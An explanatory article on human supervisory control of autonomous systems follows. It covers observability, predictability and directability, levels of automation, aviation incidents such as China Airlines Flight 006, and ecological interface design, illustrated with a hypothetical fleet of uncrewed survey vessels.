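# Observability and Predictability as Requirements for Human Control of Autonomous Systems

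## What a supervisor of autonomous systems has to control

Observability lets people see what a machine is doing, and predictability lets them anticipate what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, treat both as requirements for human control of autonomous systems. They usually add directability, which lets people change what the machine does. The requirements apply to flight computers, planetary rovers, drones and any other machine that runs for a while without a person at the controls.

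Supervisors of autonomous systems set goals, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong, but rarely steer the systems directly. This arrangement is called supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines it as a process in which a human operator intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer acts on the task through its own sensors and actuators.

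In a hypothetical example, an operator in an office ashore supervises four uncrewed vessels that map the seabed with sonar. Each vessel sails up and down parallel lines across its own patch. Several times a second, its computer measures the vessel's position, compares it with the line, and adjusts the rudder and engine to correct for drift from wind and current. Engineers call this closing the control loop. Nobody could do it by hand for four vessels at once. The operator works on a much slower cycle, assigning patches in the morning, checking the displays every few minutes and changing the plan perhaps twice a day.

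The idea of supervising autonomous systems took shape in research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of these vehicles and their mechanical arms. Because no fully autonomous machine could do that work, they proposed giving the computer part of the job under a person's supervision. They expected that as computers improved and took over some functions, the remaining human functions would become more demanding, and good interaction between person and machine would become more necessary.

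### The work system and the person in it

How well the operator controls the fleet depends on the whole work system, which is the people, machines, tasks and surroundings that together get a piece of work done. Here it includes the operator, the displays, the satellite link, the survey plan, the weather and the fishing boats that cross the area. If the link starts to delay every message by half a minute, the vessels become harder to control even though nothing on board has changed. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that performance and safety in socio-technical systems come from the fit between people and technology, not from the technology alone.

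Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting how it will develop. For example, an operator perceives that a vessel has slowed, understands that a fishing boat is ahead of it, and expects it to speed up once the boat has passed. Because situation awareness is a state of the operator, a display can show the drop in speed clearly while the operator, looking at another vessel, is unaware of it. Situation awareness is also hard to measure. Cummings and colleagues note that questioning people during a task may disturb the task, and that people's ratings of their own awareness reflect how they judge themselves more than what they know. Researchers also disagree about how closely situation awareness is related to performance.

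The other term is workload, the mental effort that a person's tasks demand at a given time. Cummings and colleagues plot performance against workload as an upside-down U, adapted from a law that the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson published in 1908. People perform best under a moderate load and poorly when they have almost nothing to do or a heavy load. The peak shifts with the task, the pace, the person's training and many other factors, so a designer cannot use the curve to determine how many vessels a person can safely supervise.

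More automation generally lowers the supervisor's workload in routine operation. But the supervisor's skills fade, their awareness drops if the machine gives too little feedback, and they take longer to diagnose a failure when they have to take over. Too little automation overloads them with routine work under time pressure.

### Two senses of autonomy

The word autonomy covers both self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness, which is how far it may decide for itself how to do the task. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates self-sufficiency with the Roomba, a household robot that vacuums a room unaided. Its example of low self-directedness is a Mars rover that NASA engineers kept under tight control.

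A machine's abilities may not match the freedom it is given, and a mismatch in either direction causes trouble. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes the early Mars rovers as a case of under-reliance. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but because a failure would have been so costly, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The opposite error is over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom leaves the burden on its operator.

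Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a machine that is both capable and free to act can still cause difficulty, because the people who work with it may no longer understand what it is doing. David Woods, a coauthor, calls this "strong silent automation", which does the job but gives people too few signals to anticipate its actions or coordinate with it.

Both kinds of autonomy also depend on the task, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to navigate a set course without help. They were fully autonomous for that task, but perhaps could not have done a different one, such as fetching groceries.

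Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, turn this dependence into a formula. Consider every course of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, from every possible starting state. They call this set the robot's behaviour potential, BP. The part of the set that reaches the goal in time is the success potential, SP. A robot's fulfilment is the ratio of their sizes:

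fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Suppose a survey vessel's program could lead to 1,000 equally weighted courses of events, and the vessel finishes its line in 950 of them. Its fulfilment is 0.95, and in the other 50 it needs help. A thermostat whose only job is to keep a room at or below a set temperature has a fulfilment of 1 if its air conditioner is strong enough, although it can do almost nothing. Fulfilment measures how much help a machine needs overall, but a supervisor has to notice when one of the 50 bad cases has begun.

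### Levels of automation

Many designers describe the division of labour between person and machine with a single scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report. The version in common use has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers the person a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. If a fishing boat blocked its path, a survey vessel at level 5 would ask permission to turn. At level 6 it would announce the turn and allow a limited time for a veto, and at level 8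 it would turn and report it only if asked.

Johnson and colleagues object that the scale measures the machine's independence and leaves out the ways in which person and machine rely on each other. Later users are partly to blame, because they cut the original table down to a list of what the computer does and applied the list to whole missions. The original three-page table set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step".

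Some of the objections also apply to the original scale. It mixes work on the task, such as selecting an action, with teamwork, such as telling a partner about it. Its order is also doubtful. A computer that only gathers options ranks near the bottom, but if it filters them and the person has no other source, it has much of the power. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description of level 6 has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the table gives the person no function for stopping anything.

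Sheridan's scale also describes the person's role, so the charge that it describes a machine alone goes too far. Goodrich and colleagues read its levels as taking the robot's ability for granted and specifying a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, ending or intervening in a behaviour. Even the shortened list mentions the person on seven of its ten lines. But it omits whether the person can carry out the role it assigns.

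The Patriot air-defence missile shows how much that omission can matter. In its automatic mode, which matches level 6, the crew has about 15 seconds to veto a launch. Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left the system in this mode, even though the radar had a known fault that put false targets on the screen when other Patriot batteries operated nearby. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues trace the incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of human limits in supervisory control. Fifteen seconds was too short for the crew to rule out a false target or check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly, so their veto gave them little control. The mode would still have matched level 6 if they had had a good display and a minute to think.

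A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further than most critics and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues quote its reasoning that a mission consists of many functions, which change over time and often run at once, and that each function can have its own division of work between human and computer.

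Designers still use levels, but some now mix them. Van Tuijn and colleagues applied an eight-level scale to a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels, a case close to the invented one. They built one interface in which the computer proposes tasks and the human selects among them, and another in which the human sets goals and the computer acts on them. Two naval experts tried both and had no clear favourite. The team then designed a mixture, in which the computer gathers and interprets information largely by itself but needs human approval for safety-critical actions. Two further experts preferred different levels for different steps. Four experts are a small sample, and the contents of the mixed design are more informative than their preferences. Besides levels, the design includes access to the unfiltered data and reasons for each interpretation and proposed action. The designers had to specify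 these features separately because a level number does not specify them.

### Where the three requirements came from

A separate line of work started from what the person needs. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) rejected the habit of blaming "human error" when people and machines fail together. They argued that many such systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, so prediction was part of this requirement and was not named separately. Directability lets users redirect the automation smoothly when they see a need to intervene.

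Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) began with teams of people in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. They argued that teamwork depends on an agreement to cooperate, common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions), and the members' ability to predict and direct one another. People whose tasks depend on each other can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead.

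Klein and colleagues then turned the analysis into ten challenges for machines. The third is mutual predictability, the fourth is directability, and the fifth requires machines to make their status and intentions obvious to their teammates. The fifth drew on studies of airliners, which found that flight management systems, the most highly automated equipment on the flight deck, often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

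*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) joined observability, predictability and directability into one framework, sorted eight of the ten challenges under them and built a design method on the result. Part of this grouping had appeared in 2006, when Sycara and Sukthankar listed team knowledge, mutual predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues also found similar needs in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands and were often unsure why it had made a decision. Stubbs and colleagues concluded, without testing this, that a view of the robot at work would have let the team sort out its problems.

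In this tradition, a system is observable if others can see and interpret what matters about its state, intentions, reasons and limits. It is predictable if others can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on them in their own plans. It is directable if others can change its goals, plans or actions in time to matter. Johnson and colleagues apply all three properties in both directions, so a machine should also be able to observe and anticipate the people it works with. They want designers to provide enough of each property to support the work rather than maximise it, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

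### One vessel slows down

Suppose one of the four survey vessels drops from five knots to two. No alarm sounds, and the other three hold their speed. The operator ashore wants to know what the vessel is doing, what it will do next, and how to change that.

The operator cannot tell from the displayed speed why the vessel has slowed. It may be giving way to a fishing boat, trying to get a cleaner sonar picture, or saving its battery for the trip home, or it may have weed around its propeller. What it does next depends on the cause. If a fishing boat is in the way, the vessel will be back at five knots in a few minutes and the operator should leave it alone. If the battery is low, the vessel is about to abandon its line and somebody has to reassign the rest of its patch. If the propeller is fouled, the vessel will keep losing speed and start to drift, and a command to speed up will make things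 worse.

The operator also has a deadline, and nobody is watching the other three vessels in the meantime. If a shipping lane lies eight minutes downwind and the operator needs ten minutes to find out about the weed, then even with a working console, the operator has lost control of the vessel.

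## Observability: seeing what the system is doing and why

When the survey vessel drops to two knots, the operator ashore can see its speed accurately but doesn't know why it slowed. Both parts of the definition of observability used by Johnson and colleagues apply here. The machine has to make the relevant aspects of its status available to others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The people who work with it have to be able to notice and interpret those signals.

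Observability depends on the operator as well as the machine. If the vessel sends the code AV3 whenever it gives way to traffic, an operator who has never learned the code will not know why it slowed. The same console may make a fleet observable to an operator who helped design it, but not to a substitute at the end of a night shift.

### From data to insight

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA on airline cockpits, ties observability to the mental work a person must do to extract meaning from the available data. Data availability means only that the data exist somewhere in some form. Christoffersen and Woods later said users should see what the automation is doing "relative to the state of the process". For example, a rudder angle of 20 degrees is unremarkable in a strong crosswind but alarming in a calm.

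Adding data can make the mental work harder. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a "keyhole" effect in which people see a computer's huge network of displays one screen at a time and get lost or miss the page that matters.

Woods and Sarter judge observability by whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. They rate the autopilot's mode labels on the main flight display very low by that standard. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". They argue that telling pilots to look harder generally does not help, and that minor changes to the labels would not help either.

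They asked for displays that draw attention to events and transitions, show what should happen next and when, and form patterns that a pilot can check at a glance. The moving map in modern cockpits does this well for horizontal navigation, because it shows the aircraft, its route and what lies ahead in one picture. Vertical navigation is harder to draw, and in 1998 Woods and Sarter were still urging the industry to build and test prototypes. A comparable display for the survey fleet would mark the moment when a vessel slowed, project its track over the next ten minutes, and show the four vessels side by side so that a straggler stands out.

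### What has to be observable

Designers need a list of what to show. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, written for the US research organisation MITRE, set observability requirements for a system's reliability, its current activity and its intentions. They also want people to have insight into the information sources and calculations behind its recommendations. With state and limits added, the list has six items:

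| Item | Example from a survey vessel |
| --- | --- |
| State | The battery is at 38 per cent and the vessel is 12 metres off its line |
| Current activity | It is giving way to a fishing boat |
| Intention | It will return to the line in four minutes and finish it |
| Reasons | At its earlier speed it would have passed within 30 metres of the boat |
| Limits | The rudder is at 28 degrees out of a possible 35, so little correction is left |
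| Reliability | In waves this high, its radar misses about one small boat in ten |

An intention in this sense is the current plan in the machine's program. The operator can read it on a display, but whether the vessel will follow it is a question of predictability. McDermott and colleagues call predictability a forward-looking extension of observability, so the two are not sharply distinct.

### Control theory, telemetry, transparency and explainability

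Control engineers use the word observability in a purely mathematical sense. For them a system is observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can work out its internal state from its outputs over a finite time. Take a vessel that moves along a straight line at a constant but unknown speed *v*, with position *p*₀ now and *p*₁ one second later:

- Measure position only: *v* = *p*₁ − *p*₀, so two readings give both position and speed.
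- Measure speed only: the readings are *v*, *v*, *v*, ... for every starting position, so they never reveal where the vessel is.

The vessel is observable with the position sensor but not with the speed sensor. This definition doesn't involve a person, so a system can satisfy it while its supervisor doesn't know what it is doing. For example, a computer could use the motor current, propeller speed and vessel speed to infer that there is weed around the propeller. If those three numbers are on different pages of the console, the system still meets the control engineer's condition, but the operator may never make the connection. Conversely, the message "giving way to traffic, back on line at 10:40" may be all the operator needs, even though nobody could reconstruct the vessel's full internal state from it.

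Software engineers have a similar definition based on telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends out. IBM's *What is observability engineering?* defines observability as the ability to understand a complex system's internal condition solely from its external outputs, specifically its telemetry. It says the aim is to turn raw data into "actionable insights", which is close to Woods and Sarter's view. But a blog post, *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023), argues that every observability product rests on unstated assumptions about how the system works and how its users perceive and think. Its author had never seen anyone in the field cite the relevant research, such as work from the 1980s on describing a system at several levels of abstraction. This is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with IBM's definition, which starts from the data.

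Transparency is what an interface shows about a machine's state, reasoning and expected results. Writers disagree about how it relates to observability. McDermott and colleagues define observability as a suitable degree of transparency, while *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes observability as a step towards transparent design. Treating transparency as a means to observability is more useful, because disclosure does not always inform the operator. A console that scrolls through all 400 of a vessel's variables shows nearly everything, but the operator may still miss the weed. Designers therefore have to decide how much to disclose, a question researchers have studied in experiments.

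Explainability concerns whether people can get an understandable account of why a machine did one thing rather than another. Saghafian and colleagues found that the literature on automation uses the term in much the same way as transparency. Reasons, whether a vessel logs them or a language model writes them out before it answers, are only one of the six items in the table. A vessel might be able to explain perfectly why it slowed down, but an operator who had not noticed the change would not ask. Another vessel might steer by a learned program whose reasons nobody can state, while its display clearly shows what it is doing, its planned path and how much rudder it has left.

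### Automation that compensates silently

Automation is hardest to observe when it hides a fault by compensating for it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the accidents critics blamed on too much automation were instead caused by automation that gave people too little feedback.

One of his cases came from an airline captain's 1987 report to NASA. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although the engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the growing imbalance without alerting the crew.

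Norman suggested that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked that he was correcting more and more and wondered why. The autopilot made the same corrections and moved the same wheel, so the information was in the cockpit, but nothing drew attention to it. Norman then took part in an informal replay of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

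Human pilots communicate less reliably than the comparison suggests. Norman's paper describes a 1979 crash in which the captain stopped responding, possibly because he had died of a heart attack, and the first officer noticed nothing odd because the captain rarely answered him. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman took such cases as further evidence for his view, since the lack of communication caused harm without any automation involved.

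He also explained why designers leave feedback out. An autopilot works without it, so the job looks finished once the aircraft holds its course. Any competent programmer could add a warning about the control wheel, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that would recognise and report anomalies its designers had not foreseen.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman's best-known example is China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. The engine flamed out about a minute and a half later. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight data recorder readings to reconstruct what followed.

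With no thrust from that engine, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not control the rudder, which pilots normally use to counter uneven thrust, and could turn the wheel no more than about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
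| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until almost 10:14, the instrument that shows bank gave little cause for concern. The only signs that control was being lost were the falling airspeed and the position of the control wheel. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly look at it. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, and he did not stabilise it until 9,500 feet. Parts of the tail had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

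The crew knew about the engine fault but did not know that the autopilot had run out of correction. It stayed at or near its limit for about a minute before the captain took over. The flight engineer had reported the flameout and tried to restart the engine, the captain was watching the airspeed fall, and more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. This evidence, from the NTSB, does not support Norman's short account, in which the crew were unaware of the developing problem and ran out of time.

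The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who was preoccupied with the malfunction and did not monitor his instruments properly. It added that he relied too much on the autopilot, which "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The procedure in his training manual was to centre the wheel with rudder trim and disengage the autopilot. In the last 50 seconds, the bank indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, showed the roll, but he missed that too. He might also have missed a gauge for the autopilot's remaining margin, but it could have shown trouble while the wings were still level, before the bank indicator could.

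### Automation surprises

Pilots can also lose track of what automation is doing when nothing has broken. Woods and Sarter call it an automation surprise when an automated system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a machine responds to the same input. A pilot makes a mode error by giving a command that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another. The system can also change mode by itself, depending on its internal logic, what its sensors detect and how it interprets earlier inputs.

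The crews Woods and Sarter studied usually discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the machine acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

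Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations with pilots and instructors. They report that these breakdowns occasionally occur in normal operation, usually without serious consequences, and contribute to a small number of accidents. Their evidence is better for identifying the conditions that lead to surprises than for measuring how often surprises happen.

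They proposed feedback that builds up in stages to address silent compensation. The display would show when the automation is having difficulty, taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority. An alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late, and a sound that plays whenever the automation acts soon becomes a nuisance. They also warned against adding a new indicator after every incident, because having many separate signals in the cockpit makes it harder to find the one that matters.

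### Whether a reliable machine needs to be observable

Even a very reliable machine needs to give its operator feedback. Norman accepts that equipment would need neither an operator nor feedback if it never failed and could handle every possible situation, but no machine of his time met that standard. Saghafian and colleagues describe what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it and are less able to step in when it fails. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman concluded that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because its supervisors become complacent.

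An operator also cannot tell from a high success rate whether the current task is going wrong. Suppose a survey vessel fails on one line in 1,000. If its display looks the same on good and bad lines, an operator watching it still knows only that the chance of trouble on the current line is one in 1,000. An indicator that lights up on 90 per cent of the bad lines and 1 per cent of the good ones would improve that estimate. Over 100,000 lines, it would light up on 90 of the 100 bad lines and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so the chance of trouble when it is lit would be 90 in 1,089, or about one in twelve.

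The operator now knows which lines to check, but eleven of every twelve warnings are false. With the same indicator, a more reliable vessel produces a higher share of false warnings, and operators may learn to ignore the indicator. This is a good reason to show the rudder's remaining margin as well as a warning light, so that the operator can quickly judge whether the warning is real.

The objection does hold for details that a supervisor could never use. The operator ashore doesn't need to see the small rudder corrections each vessel makes several times a second. But the operator needs to know in advance if the rudder is going to reach its limit while the wind is still rising, because the vessel will then be unable to hold its line.

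## Observing a work system at several levels of detail

Level of detail is how finely someone describes the work, from the purpose of the mission down to a single component or action. A survey vessel's small rudder corrections and its shrinking rudder margin belong to different levels, even though data on both come from the same sensor.

Suppose the console ashore shows the fleet's average speed. If three vessels are travelling at five knots and a fault has slowed the fourth to two, the average is 4.25 knots, or 85 per cent of the planned speed. The average would be the same if a current had slowed every vessel to 4.25 knots. An operator therefore cannot tell from the average whether to attend to one vessel or revise the timetable.

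Separate pages for each vessel can hide a slowdown across the whole fleet. If a page turns amber only when its vessel falls more than 20 per cent below its planned speed, all four pages stay green when a current slows every vessel by less than that. The operator would have to compare the pages to notice that the whole fleet is slow and will finish late.

### Three ways to change level

An operator can zoom in from the whole to a part, for example from the fleet to one vessel, then to its propulsion system and then to the motor.

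An observer can also change the time scale. If a vessel spends five minutes of an hour at two knots and the rest at five, its hourly average is still 4.75 knots, so the slowdown is easy to miss. A ten-second trace shows mostly waves. Some faults appear only over weeks. Barnacles that slow the vessel by a further 0.05 knots each day take about three weeks to slow it by a full knot, and no chart of a single day will reveal them.

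The operator can also move between ends and means, a relation that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen built into what he called the abstraction hierarchy. The same propeller can be described as a piece of bronze under the stern, a device that pushes water backwards, part of the propulsion system, a user of battery energy, or something the survey depends on.

An operator can change the level of abstraction independently of how much of the system they look at. For example, they can ask about the purpose of one pump or the physical condition of the whole fleet. Analysts therefore often combine the abstraction hierarchy with a breakdown of the system into parts, as Kwok (2007) did for the turbine systems of Forsmark 3, a Swedish nuclear reactor.

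### The abstraction hierarchy and the slowing vessel

The hierarchy has five levels. From any level, asking "why?" leads up and asking "how?" leads down.

| Level | What it describes | On the survey vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Map the patch on time, without a collision |
| Abstract function | The balances and priorities that the purpose depends on | Energy from the battery has to become forward motion |
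| Generalised function | The jobs to do, whatever equipment does them | Propulsion, steering, sensing, communication |
| Physical function | What each component does and can do | The motor turns the shaft, and the propeller pushes water |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what condition they are in | One propeller, under the stern |

When the vessel drops from five knots to two, the operator can start at the top level. The remaining 60 nautical miles of survey line would take 12 hours at five knots but will take 30 at two. The slowdown matters because it will make the map late, but the operator can't see the cause at this level.

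One level down, the operator compares the energy going in with the motion coming out. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A vessel that has slowed from five knots to two on purpose should therefore need only about 6 per cent of its earlier power:

(2 / 5)³ = 0.064

If the motor used 1,000 watts before, it should now use about 64, but it is using 900. This makes three of the operator's four explanations unlikely, because a vessel that slows to give way, get a cleaner sonar picture or save its battery would use less power.

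The next level shows which job is going wrong. Steering and sensing are normal. The vessel's speed through the water is two knots, the same as its speed over the ground, so a current is not slowing it. The problem is therefore in propulsion.

The operator looks at the components to see how propulsion is failing. The motor current is 80 per cent above normal, but the propeller is turning at half its usual speed. A propeller that had lost a blade would be easier to turn, so something must be holding this one back. At the level of physical form, the chart shows that the vessel crossed a mat of floating weed just before it slowed. A camera under the stern could confirm that weed is caught in the propeller.

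Going back up the hierarchy shows the consequences. With weed around its propeller, the vessel has little propulsion and is draining its battery. It will soon drift towards the shipping lane, which threatens the mission more than a late map does.

The operator could reach this diagnosis even if the designers had never thought of weed. A fault message exists only if somebody foresaw the fault, but anything that wastes power, including a rope or a failing bearing, upsets the energy balance.

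### Ecological interface design

A conventional mimic diagram shows the equipment with a reading beside each part. On the survey vessel, it would show motor current, propeller speed and vessel speed as three numbers, and the operator would have to work out the energy balance. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen developed around 1990, displays the balance along with the other levels of the hierarchy.

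Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) describe two parts to the method in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Designers analyse the work to find out what information people need, then choose graphics that suit the ways people process it. People may respond directly to what they see, follow a familiar rule or reason from what they know about the system. A display for the vessel could draw one bar for the power in use and another for the power expected at the present speed, with a line joining their tops. The line is level in normal running and slopes steeply when there is weed around the propeller, so the operator can see the problem without calculating anything.

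Researchers first tested such displays in the laboratory. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment that compared an ecological interface with a more traditional piping and instrumentation diagram. Participants started up, tuned and shut down DURESS II, a real-time simulation of an industrial process involving heat and flowing water, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. The length of the experiment matters because a display that seems helpful or confusing on the first day may not seem so after months of practice.

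According to Lau and colleagues, many laboratory studies had found that ecological interfaces improved performance. Jamieson had confirmed many of these findings in a full-scale petrochemical simulator with professional operators. There was less evidence for power plants, and two earlier studies had used university students.

Lau and colleagues therefore tested six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, the type of nuclear plant the crews operated. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results are for the turbine operators.

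The operators used three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, the advanced set added some graphics and small trend charts to the same diagrams, and the third set was ecological. Each crew worked through six scenarios, and the plant's procedures could resolve only three of them. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the main alarms, then dealt with the disturbance for 30 to 40 minutes. An expert awarded points for actions that matched solutions written in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores statistically for the operators' own ratings of their workload.

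The ecological displays had a clear advantage only for monitoring before the alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. In the other three situations, the differences between the displays were negligible. Averaged over all situations, the displays did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.41). The interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

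Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed situation awareness in the same research programme. The ecological displays helped situation awareness in events the plant was not designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in events where procedures were available.

The theory had predicted that ecological displays would also help operators deal with an unforeseen disturbance after noticing it, but the study found no such benefit. One possible reason is that all three display sets had the same alarm displays, which may have shown every crew where to look, though Lau and colleagues did not test this. With six crews, each combination of display, scenario type and phase had only six scores, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

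The experiment also changed the information and the graphics at the same time. Its results support using the whole design to notice unforeseen problems, but they cannot show how much of the benefit came from displaying the higher levels of the hierarchy.

### The keyhole problem

An operator can lose track of the system even when the display contains every level, because of the keyhole effect that Sarter and Woods described. If each of four survey vessels reports 400 variables and the console can show 40 at a time, the fleet's data fills 40 pages. An operator with one page open sees 2.5 per cent of the data and has to remember or guess the rest.

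People who operate robots remotely have the same difficulty with space. *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination* reports that they call it looking through a "soda straw", because they see the remote place only through the robot's sensors. The researchers based a simulated search-and-rescue task on experiences from the World Trade Center response. In pilot studies, the usual performance measures were inadequate for analysing how people controlled the robot and explored, so the researchers used fractal analysis of the paths. A count of victims found, for instance, would not show whether an operator had searched systematically or wandered lost.

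In 1984 Woods proposed that designers aim for visual momentum. Bennett and Flach (2012), in *Visual Momentum Redux*, define it as how well an interface helps people move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. Film editors face a similar problem when they cut from one shot to another without confusing the audience. Ways to increase visual momentum include a "long shot", which is an overview of the whole system, and landmarks that help people recognise where they are. Bennett and Flach apply the idea to moves between screens, within a screen and within a single graphic.

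There are several ways to combine an overview with detail. Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson (2008), in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, sort them into four groups:

- Overview and detail: the two views occupy separate areas of the screen. On the survey console, a strip showing all four vessels could stay at the top while the operator opens a motor page below it.
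- Zooming: one view replaces the other. Detail gets the whole screen, but the operator loses sight of the other vessels.
- Focus and context: the detailed part appears inside the wider view, as when a map enlarges the area around one vessel and compresses the rest.
- Cues: the display highlights some items or suppresses others. This saves space, but somebody has to decide in advance what deserves highlighting.

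When an operator supervises several machines, an overview that stays on the screen has an advantage over zooming, because one machine may get into trouble while the operator is studying another. The overview takes up space and the operator still has to look at it, but the problem is visible there.

If the operator clicks on the moment when the vessel slowed, the motor page should open at that moment with that vessel selected. Otherwise the operator may compare the speed at 10:31 with the motor current at 10:36, or look at the wrong vessel's motor. Showing the vessel's name, colour and position in the same place on every page also makes it easier to return to the previous one.

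### A plan display for fighter pilots

A recent design uses the abstraction hierarchy to decide what stays on the screen. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a cockpit display for fighter pilots who manage several drones. A planning system proposes missions for the drones. The pilot watches the current plan, chooses between alternatives and changes a plan if necessary, all while doing other work. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, analysed the job with military pilots and filled in the five levels as follows:

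| Level | Information about the plan |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Expected overall success rate |
| 2 | Compliance with the mission's objectives; level of risk |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and use of resources; risk to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces; risk of a mishap |
| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance |
| 5 | Physical elements, such as the state of the engine and hydraulics |

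The top three levels are always visible, and the pilot can open the lower two by clicking on an icon. Icons are light grey when everything is normal, yellow for a moderate deviation and red for a large one. Ernst and colleagues place this design between ecological interface design, which they say always shows every level, and "dark" displays, which show only deviations from normal.

In their example, the plan has an expected success rate of 40 per cent, with 60 per cent compliance and 80 per cent risk. Red icons mark the danger to the drones and a problem with tasking, and a yellow icon marks inefficient use of resources. If a missile battery appears near the target, the planning system offers alternatives, and the display shows them beside the current plan so the pilot can compare the plans at each level.

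The example also shows why the headline number is not enough. Ernst and colleagues describe the success rate as the sum of the two figures below it, but 60 and 80 do not add up to 40. An average would fit if the planning system first turned 80 per cent risk into 20 per cent safety:

(60 + 20) / 2 = 40

Under that rule, a plan with 20 per cent compliance and 40 per cent risk would also score 40. A pilot who saw only the top level could not tell a dangerous plan that achieves most of its objectives from a safer one that achieves few of them. The pilot can see this difference at the second level, whatever the actual formula is.

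In earlier simulator studies of this style of display, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately and rated the displays as clear. Those studies concerned the state of aircraft and the risks of flying them. Fighter pilots had yet to evaluate the mission-plan version when Ernst and colleagues published the design.

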